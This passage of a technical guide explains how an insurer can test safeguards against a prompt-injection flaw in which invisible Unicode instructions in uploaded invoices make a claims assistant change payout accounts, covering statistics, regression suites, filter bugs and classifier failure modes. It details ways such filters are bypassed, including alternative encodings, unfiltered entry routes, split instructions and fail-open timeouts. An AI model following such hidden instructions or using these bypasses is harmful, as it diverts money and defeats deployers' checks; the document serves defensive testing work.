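All six failures of the system-prompt wrapper came from one of the ten variants, which worked in 6 of its 30 runs. An attacker who found that variant would have an 89% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The 2% average also depends heavily on which variants the insurer happened to write. Without that one, the test would have found no failures in 270 runs.

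Runs of the same variant tend to turn out alike, so each repeat adds less information than a run of a new variant. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 when runs of one variant are no more alike than runs of different variants, and 1 when runs of one variant always agree. With m runs per variant, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.2, slightly above what the insurer's own results suggest, the divisor for 30 runs per variant is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 44 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 4.3% to between 11% and 12%.

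Running the same ten variants more often would hardly help, because at this correlation they count as at most 10/0.2 = 50 independent runs. The same 300 runs would count as about 214 if the insurer spread them over 100 variants, and as the full 300 if it ran 300 variants once each. This only works if the variants are really different. Miller found that, in a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) nearly doubled once he allowed for the overlap. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. Ten translations of one hidden instruction likewise count for less than ten separate instructions. *evalci* (2026) presents free software that adjusts the standard error for this overlap.

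The insurer needs the adjustment if it claims that the wrapper stops variants of the reported invoice. If it claims only that the wrapper stops the reported invoice itself, repeated runs of that invoice are the right evidence. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about variants is a claim about the wider population, so it needs a wider interval, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score.

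### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the insurer's model judge reads 300 claim summaries and flags 12 of them, or 4%, for advising a handler to pay into a new account. Using human-labelled summaries, the insurer estimates that the judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of harmless summaries (its specificity).

The flagged share is made up of real failures that the judge caught and harmless summaries that it flagged by mistake:

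observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%. About half of the 12 flagged summaries are probably false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected failure rate is too high when failures are rare, because false alarms then outnumber missed failures, and too low when failures are common. For the insurer's judge, the error changes direction at a true rate of about 17%. A true rate of 66% without the wrapper would appear as 60%, while 2.3% with the wrapper appears as 4%, so this judge makes the wrapper look less effective than it is.

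When the failure rate is low, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. The corrected rate would be zero if the specificity were 96%, and 3.4% if it were 99%. Labelling 100 harmless summaries and finding two false alarms wouldn't distinguish these cases, because that result fits any specificity from about 93% to 99.8%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, it took about 200 labelled responses to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, which is still far too wide for a failure rate of 2%. It would be easier for the insurer to have a person read all 12 flagged summaries, and then a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

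A judge's error rates may not carry over from one set of outputs to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The insurer's judge scores 0.88. On biology questions, one judge in Fiedler's study scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on just one of them could give a confident result in the wrong direction. The insurer should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately with the wrapper on and off, since the wrapper may change how the summaries read. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free tool that corrects small tests for judge error, and reports that such corrections perform poorly with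 very few labelled examples.

Retries raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of finding a real failure. A judge with 98% specificity has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses, and an attack that works 2% of the time has the same chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating harmful requests unchanged appeared to succeed for 100% of them when the check only looked for refusal phrases, compared with 50% according to a model judge and 42% according to an informal reading by people.

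### Setting the threshold before testing

The insurer should fix the pass threshold, the variants and the number of runs before the first test. Otherwise a tester can easily keep testing until the result looks good. If the wrapper fails 2% of the time, a tester who runs up to three batches of 50 has a 74% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures.

Published guidance doesn't provide a number of test runs to use. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and list the threshold and the number of runs as open problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft written partly for deployers, but the draft covers standard benchmarks. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes safeguard testing.

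For a flaw that nobody triggers on purpose, the threshold is the number of failures the deployer can accept divided by its traffic. A company that processes 20,000 documents a month and can accept 20 wrong dates needs a failure rate below 0.1%. To pass, it needs about 2,995 runs without a failure on documents typical of its traffic.

When there is an attacker, the calculation starts from the harm. Suppose a diverted payout costs the insurer £8,000, the insurer expects ten dishonest repair shops a year to try the attack, and it will accept an average loss of £4,000 a year. This allows an average of one success every two years, or a 5% chance of success for each shop. If a shop can send 50 documents before anyone notices, the failure rate per document has to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/50), which is about 0.1%. The insurer again needs roughly 3,000 clean runs. At the correlation assumed earlier, it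 would also need about 600 variants, since no number of repeats can make up for having fewer. Because an attacker will look for the variant that works best, the insurer should also limit how many times any single variant may fail.

A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good wrappers. A wrapper with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The insurer can decide in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

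Limiting how many tries a shop gets often takes less work than running more tests. If the insurer sends a shop's documents to a human reviewer after five suspicious uploads, the acceptable failure rate rises to about 1%, and 300 clean runs, each on a different variant, are enough. This only works if the insurer can recognise a suspicious upload that failed, and if a blocked shop can't start again under another name.

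## Building a regression suite from one report

The flaw report contains only one invoice, but the insurer needs a few hundred variants of it to support its claim. The insurer has to write these itself and keep them as a regression suite, a stored set of test cases that it reruns after every change to check that the flaw has not returned.

### Where the flaw and the wrapper differ

The most useful variants still trigger the flaw but no longer match what the wrapper checks for. To find them, the insurer lists what the flaw depends on beside what the wrapper checks for. OpenAI's first filter against repeated words checked for a single repeated token, but the flaw depended only on long repetition, so Dropbox's prompt got past the filter by repeating a two-token sequence.

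The insurer's flaw depends on text that the model can decode and a person can't see. The model must also treat that text as an instruction, and the assistant must have some way to act on it. The filter checks uploaded documents for certain characters, so it could miss other invisible characters, text that arrives by another route, and characters that a later processing step produces.

Rewording the hidden instruction hardly tests this filter, which deletes the characters whatever they spell. Rewording is a good test of the line in the system prompt, because some wordings may override it. The rule on payout details checks who is changing the account, so variants for that rule should try to get the handler to make the change. The insurer may use more than one wrapper, so it includes all of these variants in the suite.

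Programmers leave similar gaps when they repair ordinary software. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects that people use to build and run language-model products. Patches existed for 300 of them, but 24 of the patches (8%) did not work, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning experiments, a check meant to stop users from deleting files outside a permitted folder missed forbidden paths written in URL encoding, the codes that stand for special characters in web addresses. The next version decoded the path twice and mishandled tabs and line breaks, so attackers could still disguise it. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, a patch blocked model-written code that contained certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names, but attackers could still get harmful code through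 by writing it without underscores.

The 8% is probably an underestimate, because a bad patch is counted only after someone finds a way around it. The insurer has no reason to expect its filter to do better, since the filter leaves the flaw in place.

### Seven ways to vary the input

The insurer can change the attack's wording, language, encoding, file format, length, position in the conversation, number of turns, and route into the product.

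A filter that catches a request in plain language can miss the same request in a different encoding or format. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave Meta's classifier Llama Guard 100 unsafe requests. It caught 72% of them in plain language, 50% when they were wrapped in a template of harmless-looking instructions, 20% when they were embedded in program code, and 12% when they were written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. The researchers measured only whether the classifier flagged each request, so some of the disguised requests might not have worked on a model.

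Length matters because some filters read only part of a long input. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, used a classifier that could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and they cut the middle out of longer inputs. A filter set up this way would miss an instruction in the middle of a long repair report.

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) cites research in which GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages that are rare in training data, because its safety training had not covered those languages. It also warns that single-message tests have limited value for products that use the conversation history, since some attacks work only after several turns. In one study it cites, people were far better than the automated methods of the time at finding these multi-turn attacks. People are less useful for producing many wordings, because crowdsourced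 attacks tend to follow the same few templates.

The suite needs separate cases for each entry route because a detector that works on typed text may fail on documents. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests detectors for planted instructions, with separate test sets for those typed by a user and those inside a document. It also cites research in which several commercial detectors failed on planted instructions that arrived indirectly.

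The insurer settles on 240 attack cases and hides 60 of them from the people who tune the wrappers:

| What varies | Open cases | Number | Held-out cases | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Orders, polite requests, false corrections | 30 | Instructions written by the fraud team | 10 |
| Language | English, French, Polish | 24 | Welsh, Dutch | 8 |
| Encoding and format | The reported characters and one zero-width code, in PDF and Word files | 48 | A second zero-width code, in saved emails | 16 |
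| Length | One-page invoices, 40-page reports | 18 | 200-page files | 6 |
| Position in the conversation | First upload, upload after ten messages | 12 | Upload after the assistant has summarised the claim | 4 |
| Several turns | Instruction split between two documents | 18 | Instruction split between a document and a message | 6 |
| Entry route | Typed text, uploaded files, retrieved web pages | 30 | Output from a tool | 10 |
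| Total | | 180 | | 60 |

Encoding and entry route account for more than 40% of the cases because the filter is most likely to have gaps there. Most cases change one thing about the reported invoice, so a failure points to its cause. The insurer can't test every combination because five options for each of the seven properties would make 78,125 cases. It can add combinations it has reason to suspect, such as a second encoding that arrives through a tool.

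The suite also needs 200 benign near-neighbours, legitimate inputs that resemble the attack, so that the insurer can later measure false blocks. *Confidently Wrong* uses a similar set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The insurer collects invoices in Persian, which uses a zero-width character in normal spelling, and messages with the Scottish flag emoji, which contains characters from the same Unicode block as the reported attack. It also collects letters from customers who really have changed banks.

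### How far one example goes

A language model can write most of the variants of the reported example. Peng and colleagues tested how much protection this gives when a defender has seen only one successful instance of an attack. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they had a model write 1,000 imitations aimed at a range of harmful requests. They used the imitations to build five kinds of defence, including a classifier trained on them and a set of text-matching rules.

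The researchers tested the defences on fresh attacks that used the same strategies and on unseen, altered versions of those strategies. For example, one strategy hid the request in a simple letter-shifting cipher or in number codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The trained classifier worked best, reducing the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered versions.

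Most of that protection came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the single examples alone, attacks across both test sets succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the imitations. With one example of each strategy, the text-matching rules also cut the success of attacks using those strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. The insurer's filter is a list of characters, so it is more like those rules than the classifier.

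The altered versions were still based on the six known strategies, and nobody designed attacks against the finished defences. A 15-fold reduction also leaves up to one in 15 of the previously successful attacks working, which is enough for an attacker who can retry.

A later paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts with more examples. It describes how the security company Sangfor updates its commercial filter. For each new jailbreak technique, staff collect at least 30 examples, and language models turn these into about 4,000 training cases, half of them harmless. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless cases must look like attacks, so that the filter doesn't learn to block a style of writing regardless of its content. The paper reports that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over, and took 16 to 24 hours to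 adapt to a threat. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor or interned there, and no outside group has checked the figures. An insurer with one flaw report would struggle to find 30 real examples, so it should expect a weaker result.

Generated variants can also stop being attacks. In one of Peng and colleagues' failed imitations, a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for a device to warn the community in an emergency. Neither a filter that lets this through nor a model that answers it has failed. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a related effect from a test in which a model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts until they no longer resembled the stored attacks. Of the reworded prompts, 1.4% got past the whole defence and jailbroke the model, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The researchers suggest that the rewording removed some of what made the prompts work.

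The insurer should therefore run every candidate variant with the wrapper off and count it as an attack case only if it changes the payout account at least once. Ten runs per variant would be a reasonable start. A variant that rarely works may fail all ten, so the insurer can keep rejected variants and retry them when the model changes.

### Choosing what to hold out

Picking 60 of the 240 cases at random would make the held-out set too easy, because each hidden case would have closely related cases in the open set. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. He trained a detector and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The detector scored 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but 0.912 when he left out each collection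 in turn and tested on it. Part of the reason is that the detector could learn to recognise a collection by its formatting, which is enough to get the answer right if every example in that collection is malicious.

A narrower flaw may be easier to generalise. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's system prompt. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so they may share features. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from one pool, so the detector might have learned to recognise that pool, the problem Fomin describes.

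The insurer holds out whole groups of cases, such as one encoding, two languages and one entry route. A colleague outside the project writes these cases and stores them where the people tuning the wrappers can't open them. The benign documents should come from the same customers and file types as the attack cases. Otherwise a trained filter could pass by learning which documents the test team made.

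A test case can be unseen for one component of a safeguard but not for another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters on both a model's input and its output. Its held-out set contained requests disguised in ways that had not been used to train the input filter. The output filter did better on this set than on the ordinary one. The paper notes that the disguises were new only to the input filter, since the output filter reads the model's answers. Some of the disguises also seemed to make those answers worse, and therefore easier to flag. If the insurer adds a filter on claim summaries, it will need held-out summaries as well as held-out invoices.

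Even if all sixty held-out cases pass five runs each, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%, because at the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the 300 runs give only as much information as 167 independent ones. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the insurer would need about 108 held-out cases that all pass five runs each.

### What to record for each case

Each stored input needs a record of how to run and judge it. For one of its open cases, the insurer records:

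| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source report | The original flaw report, with its date and the 33 failures in 50 runs without a wrapper |
| Input | The exact invoice file, uploaded as a PDF, with a zero-width code in place of the reported characters |
| Expected outcome | The payout account stays the same and the assistant summarises the visible invoice correctly |
| Judge | Software compares the claim record before and after, and a named model judge checks the summary |
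| Number of runs | One for the filter alone, five for the whole product |
| Threshold | No changed accounts |
| Versions | The pinned model version and the versions of the filter, system prompt, text-extraction software and judge |

The expected outcome describes the claim record and the content of the summary, but not the summary's exact words, which vary between runs. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) likewise recommends testing for broken requirements instead of comparing text. The record for each test case should also give the date the insurer added it, what it varies, and whether it belongs to the held-out set.

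If a case passed in March and fails in May, the insurer can tell from the recorded version numbers whether the filter, the system prompt or the model changed. Zhou adds that in regulated industries such records help a company explain to an auditor how it tested a feature at a particular time.

### Running the suite and blocking a release

A component test checks one part of the product on its own. The filter's test sends it a document's text and checks which characters come out. This test doesn't call the model, so it costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. An end-to-end test uploads the document to the whole product, then checks the claim record.

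Testing one component can give a very different result from testing the whole product. In the *GuardrailAgent* experiment, 16.1% of the reworded prompts passed the first check, which compared them with stored attacks. After a second check, 3.3% remained, and 1.4% jailbroke the model. Someone who tested only the first check would have thought the product much weaker than it was. Component tests can also make a product look safer than it is. For example, a filter may remove every hidden character when tested alone, but it can't protect against text that never passes through it. The insurer should stop a release if either kind of test fails. This includes cases where a component fails but another part of the product happens to block the attack, because that protection may not survive the next update.

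Zhou recommends running component tests on every code change and larger batches when the configuration or a dependency changes. The insurer's schedule is:

- On every change, the filter alone processes all 180 open attack cases and the 200 benign documents, and the whole product runs 20 of the attack cases once.
- Every night, the whole product runs the 180 open cases five times each and the benign documents once, which makes 1,100 runs.
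- Before a release, the colleague who keeps the held-out set runs its 60 cases five times each.

Changes to the system prompt have to trigger the tests too. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page about coding agents, recommends testing changes to an agent's written instructions as carefully as changes to code, because the instructions steer what the agent does.

GitHub, which hosts the insurer's code, can block a change from being merged until the tests pass. However, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check lets a change through if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a test that skips itself when the model provider is offline would count as a pass. If the insurer sets GitHub to run the tests only when certain files change, a change to any other file stays blocked, because GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that it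 waits for a result that never arrives. It is simpler to start the required tests on every change and report a failure whenever they can't finish.

The insurer also needs a rule for whether the suite as a whole passes. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, a guide to a testing tool, includes an example that fails a build if fewer than 95% of the tests pass. Across the insurer's 380 open and benign cases, that would allow 19 failures, and all 19 could be cases in which a payout account was changed. Langfuse, which makes software for testing AI applications, describes two stricter rules. One blocks a release if any required case fails, and the other blocks it if any case that passed in the last approved version now fails. The first rule suits the attack cases, while the second suits the benign documents because the insurer may have accepted a few known problems there.

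At a true failure rate of 0.05%, which the insurer would accept, the 900 nightly attack runs will include at least one failure on about 36% of nights. The insurer should decide in advance what happens then, so that engineers don't rerun the tests until they pass. For example, it could stop the release, have a person read the trace, and have the software run the failed case another 100 times to estimate how often it fails. The original failure stays in the record whatever the later runs show.

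The insurer should also test the gate on a product that ought to fail. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes such a test on two sets of support tickets. When the researchers removed key safety rules, the share of responses that complied with policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked versions with a much smaller fault. In a test copy of the product, the insurer can switch its filter off, then switch it back on with one character missing from its list, and confirm that the gate blocks the product both times.

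### How a suite goes stale

A suite can keep passing after it has stopped being a good test, partly because engineers tune the wrapper to it. Once they look at a held-out failure and adjust the filter, that case is no longer held out. Trying many versions has a similar effect even if nobody looks at the cases. If ten versions of a wrapper each have a true failure rate of 5% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 60 held-out cases is about 38%.

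To prevent this, the insurer runs the held-out set only before a release and tells the engineers how many cases failed, not which ones. If the engineers need to see a case to repair the wrapper, the insurer moves it to the open set and the colleague outside the project writes a replacement.

Test cases can also leak into a model's training data if the insurer publishes them or sends them to a provider whose terms allow training on customers' data. A later model might then handle those particular invoices correctly but still have the flaw. The insurer should check the provider's terms and keep the held-out set unpublished. The upstream developer needs some cases to fix the flaw, but the insurer can send it only the original report and the open cases. The insurer should also write new cases from time to time. If the old cases pass much more often than new ones of the same kind, the suite may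 have leaked, or the engineers may have tuned the wrapper to it.

Attacks also change over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The attackers were not trying to evade the detector, and its miss rate might rise faster against attackers who were.

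Weekly retraining largely solved the problem in that study. The detector labelled each week's new requests itself, and the researchers added those labels to its training data. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. Retraining works while attacks change gradually, but the detector labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. To find such attacks, the researchers combined each suspected jailbreak with other harmful requests and checked whether a model answered them. This second method missed more attacks than the retrained detector but caught some that the detector had missed.

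A regression suite needs new cases for the same reason. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) draws its test questions from records of real internal use, unusual cases found before release, and attacks the developers wrote. Zhou recommends keeping successful red-team attacks as permanent test cases. On its course page, Anthropic asks the team responsible for each incident to write a test for it, which then stays in the suite. The insurer could add the documents from which its filter removed hidden characters, after replacing customers' details with invented ones. Those documents contain only attacks the filter detected, so the suite also needs a sample of the documents that passed through unchanged.

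The insurer should keep old cases when it adds new ones, because an attacker can return to an old method if a later update removes the protection against it. However, a growing number of old cases that always pass can hide failures among the recent ones. Reporting results by the year each case was added avoids this.

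## Testing a filter, a prompt and a restriction

The insurer's 240 attack cases cover only the attacks it thought of, and how far it can test beyond them depends on the wrapper. A character filter follows an exact rule, so a computer can check it against millions of inputs. For a line in the system prompt, the insurer can only sample the model's behavior, in conditions as close as possible to the live product. It tests each wrapper in a copy of the product with the others switched off. Otherwise the filter would remove the hidden text before it reached the model, and the line in the system prompt would pass without being tested.

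### Filters with a fixed rule

The insurer first writes down a property, meaning a guarantee that the filter must meet for every input. In this case, the output must never contain a forbidden character. A property test generates many inputs and checks that the property holds for each one. Purely random text would rarely make the filter fail, so the generator should favour forbidden characters, characters just outside the forbidden range, damaged characters and passages from real invoices. The insurer adds any input that breaks the property to the regression suite.

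Such a test can find mistakes that the reported invoice would never reveal. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, examines a Java filter that people often recommend online. The filter deletes characters from the disused Unicode block in a single pass. Java stores each of those characters as two halves. If a stray first half comes before a forbidden character and a stray second half comes after it, deleting the character joins the halves into a new forbidden character.

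AWS fixes this by repeating the deletion until the text stops changing and by removing stray halves. The insurer can test for the problem by running the filter on its own output. If the second run changes anything, one pass was not enough. The test has to use the same programming language as the live filter, because Python stores these characters whole and the halves don't join. AWS removes stray halves even in Python, because many models can join neighbouring halves themselves.

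The Java filter has another bug. The comparisons at both ends of the range are off by one, so the filter keeps the first and last characters of the block. The guidance doesn't mention this bug, but its corrected code avoids it. The hidden letters in the reported invoice come from the middle of the block, so a test with that invoice would pass despite the bug.

A second property is that text without forbidden characters comes out unchanged. AWS's corrected Java code, as written, lacks this property. It checks only the last 16 bits of each character's number when looking for stray halves, so it deletes some rare Chinese characters that have nothing to do with the attack. AWS does mention that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags. It also describes a setting that blocks such messages instead of cleaning them. The expected result for the insurer's Scottish flag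 case is therefore a message with a black flag if the filter cleans messages, or a refusal if it blocks them.

Neither property helps if the list of forbidden characters is incomplete. The insurer should forbid both the disused block and the zero-width code that *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested, even if its current model reads only one of them, because it may switch to another supplier's model.

Published lists of affected models are a poor substitute for testing. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, FireTail found that Claude resisted the attack. Embrace The Red's security blog post *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes Claude models as known to follow invisible instructions and demonstrates this in a coding assistant built on them. The results may differ because the two tests used different products.

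The insurer may need its filter for a long time. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, the blogger says he reported the behaviour of Google's Gemini models in February 2024 and that Google accepted it as a valid bug. The models still behaved this way in August 2025, and more often than before, because the newer ones were better at reading the invisible characters. Even so, Google dismissed FireTail's report of the same behaviour.

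Some deployers fixed their own products in the meantime. AWS told the blogger that it had resolved the problem in Amazon Q 34 days after his report, but it published no advisory that might have alerted other deployers. Sourcegraph, a software company, fixed its coding agent, as Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes.

### Where the filter runs

A correct filter can still fail if it runs before other software decodes the file. Many file formats can write an unusual character as a code made of ordinary letters and digits. The filter finds nothing to remove in that code, so the character reaches the model after decoding. The filter should therefore run after the last decoding step. To test this, the insurer writes a forbidden character in every form that its software decodes, uploads each file, and inspects the exact text of the request sent to the model.

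The model can also decode text itself. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that attackers encode forbidden words in their prompts, or ask for an encoded answer so that an output filter misses it. A character filter can't prevent either. The insurer treats these as separate flaws because a person reading the document or the answer would at least see a strange block of text.

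Text can also reach the model without passing through the filter. Google's Jules is a coding agent that works on issues, the written descriptions of bugs and tasks on GitHub. The blogger behind Embrace The Red first gave Jules a link to an issue that contained hidden text. Google later let users assign an issue to Jules by adding a tag, and the blogger found that this copied the issue's text into Jules with the hidden characters intact. A filter that checked only linked pages would have missed them.

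A safeguard can also cover only some of a company's products. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began to detect hidden instructions in skills, which are files used to teach an agent new tasks. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that the claude.ai website did not yet detect them, and that it was unclear whether the change in Claude Code was deliberate.

Text can also reach the model through a field that nobody thinks of as a document. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes hidden text in a calendar invitation whose title looked normal to the recipient. The insurer should list every field that can end up in the model's input, including file names, email subject lines, customer names, tool results and notes from earlier conversations. It then puts a unique harmless marker and a forbidden character in each field and checks the outgoing request.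 If a marker arrives with its forbidden character, the route from that field is unfiltered.

A feature added after the test can open a route to the model that the filter doesn't cover. The insurer can guard against this with a small check just before the model call that rejects any request containing a forbidden character and alerts an engineer. The check should never trigger if the filter covers every route.

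### Classifiers

The character filter does not catch instructions in white text, so the insurer considers adding a classifier, a model trained to recognise instructions aimed at the assistant. The classifier scores each text, and the product blocks any text that scores above a threshold. The test has to use the same threshold as the live product, because a supplier's published accuracy may have been measured at a different one.

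The test should also count what the product blocked. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from about 2024, describes filters for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud that customers can set to detect an attack without blocking it. In that mode, a test that counts only detection labels could show perfect results even if every attack reached the model. Customers also set the prompt and answer filters separately, so a test of one gives no information about the other.

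Some checks depend on how the deployer assembles the request. In that version, Microsoft's detector for planted instructions examined only passages that the deployer had marked as documents. Microsoft's recommended format includes these marks, but if the insurer pasted an invoice into the prompt without them, the detector would skip it. The insurer therefore has to upload its test files through the live application and confirm that the marks are there. Microsoft's checks on users' messages examined only the latest one, so the insurer also needs test cases that split an instruction between two messages, each of which looks harmless alone.

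The software may split a long document into pieces to fit it into a classifier, then average their scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, one piece contains an instruction and scores 0.95, and 39 ordinary pieces score 0.05 each. The average is (0.95 + 39 × 0.05) / 40, or about 0.07, so the document passes. Using the highest score instead would catch it. The classifier may still miss an instruction split between two pieces if neither contains enough of it. The insurer should test the same instruction at the start, middle and end of the document, and across each cut.

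To test a classifier on the assistant's answers, the insurer gives it stored summaries that a person has labelled as harmful. Attacks on the whole product would rarely test it, because the earlier wrappers would stop most of them. The insurer then tests the live display, because if the product shows an answer while the model is still writing it, the first sentences may be on the handler's screen before the classifier flags the answer. Microsoft's streaming mode sent text to the user in segments until the filter detected a problem. The record of each run should include everything that appeared on the screen.

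Many deployers would not think to test what happens when the filter itself fails, but that case deserves a test. According to Microsoft, if the filter was down or too slow, the request went ahead without filtering. The response still carried the usual success code, and only an error message inside it showed that no filtering had taken place. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to its free Guardrails software, describes a similar default. If a check can't run, the software reports that it found no violation and continues. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

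The insurer can cause these failures on purpose in the test copy. It disconnects the classifier, delays its reply beyond the time limit, gives it an invalid model name and makes it return a garbled answer. During each failure, the insurer uploads a document with a hidden instruction. The document should wait for a human handler, and the payout account should not change. The insurer should also try very large files, because an attacker may be able to cause a timeout by sending one.

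A classifier can also detect an attack too late to stop it. OpenAI's Guardrails software runs some input checks at the same time as the model, which saves time. If the classifier takes two seconds but the model takes only one to call the function that changes the account, the log will show that the classifier caught the attack, but the claim record will contain the attacker's account. To test for this, the insurer slows the classifier by several seconds and checks the claim record. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to finish the check before the model starts when the cost or risk of starting is too high.

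According to the same guide, when several agents in a product pass work along, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. If the insurer later adds a second agent to read repair estimates, it should also send the attack cases directly to that agent. OpenAI recommends placing a check on an action next to the tool that carries out the action.

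### Added instructions

The warning about hidden text is one line in a system prompt that may be several pages long. The prompt also describes the insurer's products, sets the tone and gives sample summaries. Any of this can change how well the warning works, so testing the warning alone is of little use.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how sample exchanges change the effect of two kinds of safety instruction on small open models. A role prompt told the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt told it that its task was to give safe answers and refuse harmful requests. They then added three sample exchanges in which the assistant either answered ordinary questions, such as one about the capital of France, or refused harmful requests. The main test combined 520 harmful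 requests with six jailbreaks, giving 3,120 attacks, and another model judged whether each response was safe.

The share of safe responses with the task prompt was:

| Model | No safety prompt | Task prompt | With ordinary examples | With refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
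| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Adding three harmless questions and answers to the prompt made two of the five models less safe than they had been with no safety prompt. A deployer that tested the task prompt on Qwen-7B-Chat and then added examples to improve the model's answers would have lost all of the prompt's safety benefit without changing the safety instruction.

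Wang and colleagues conclude that examples weaken task prompts and strengthen role prompts. The first claim has better support. Examples lowered safety in eight of the ten combinations with the task prompt and in four of the ten with the role prompt. Across all four test sets, their average effect on the role prompt was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that examples draw the model's attention away from a task instruction, but they did not measure attention. They also did not test examples without a safety prompt, so the examples may have made the models less safe in general instead of weakening the instruction.

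The study covers jailbreaks on models far smaller than the one the insurer rents, so its percentages don't apply to that model. The insurer can copy the design and add the missing comparison by running the attack cases in the full production prompt with and without the warning, and with and without the sample summaries. If the account changes more often with the warning than without it, the insurer should remove the warning.

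The insurer also varies how late in the conversation the document arrives. After 40 messages, the warning is far from the text it is supposed to guard against. Some applications shorten long conversations to fit the model's limit, and a bug in that step could drop part of the system prompt. The tester should check whether the outgoing request still contains the warning, because a missing warning needs a different fix from an ineffective one.

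Finally, the tester looks for instructions in the prompt that conflict with the warning. Suppose another team has added a line telling the assistant to make any change a customer requests in a letter. The insurer's own prompt would then support a hidden instruction that claims to come from the customer. If the live prompt contains such lines, the test should include them and try the warning both before and after them.

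The warning, the examples, the point in the conversation and the conflicting line each have two settings, which makes 16 combinations. Running ten variants ten times each in every combination would take 1,600 runs. The insurer uses the same ten variants throughout, so that a difference between two combinations can't come from one having easier attacks. If it can't test every combination, it should start with the live prompt late in a conversation, with and without the warning.

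### Restrictions

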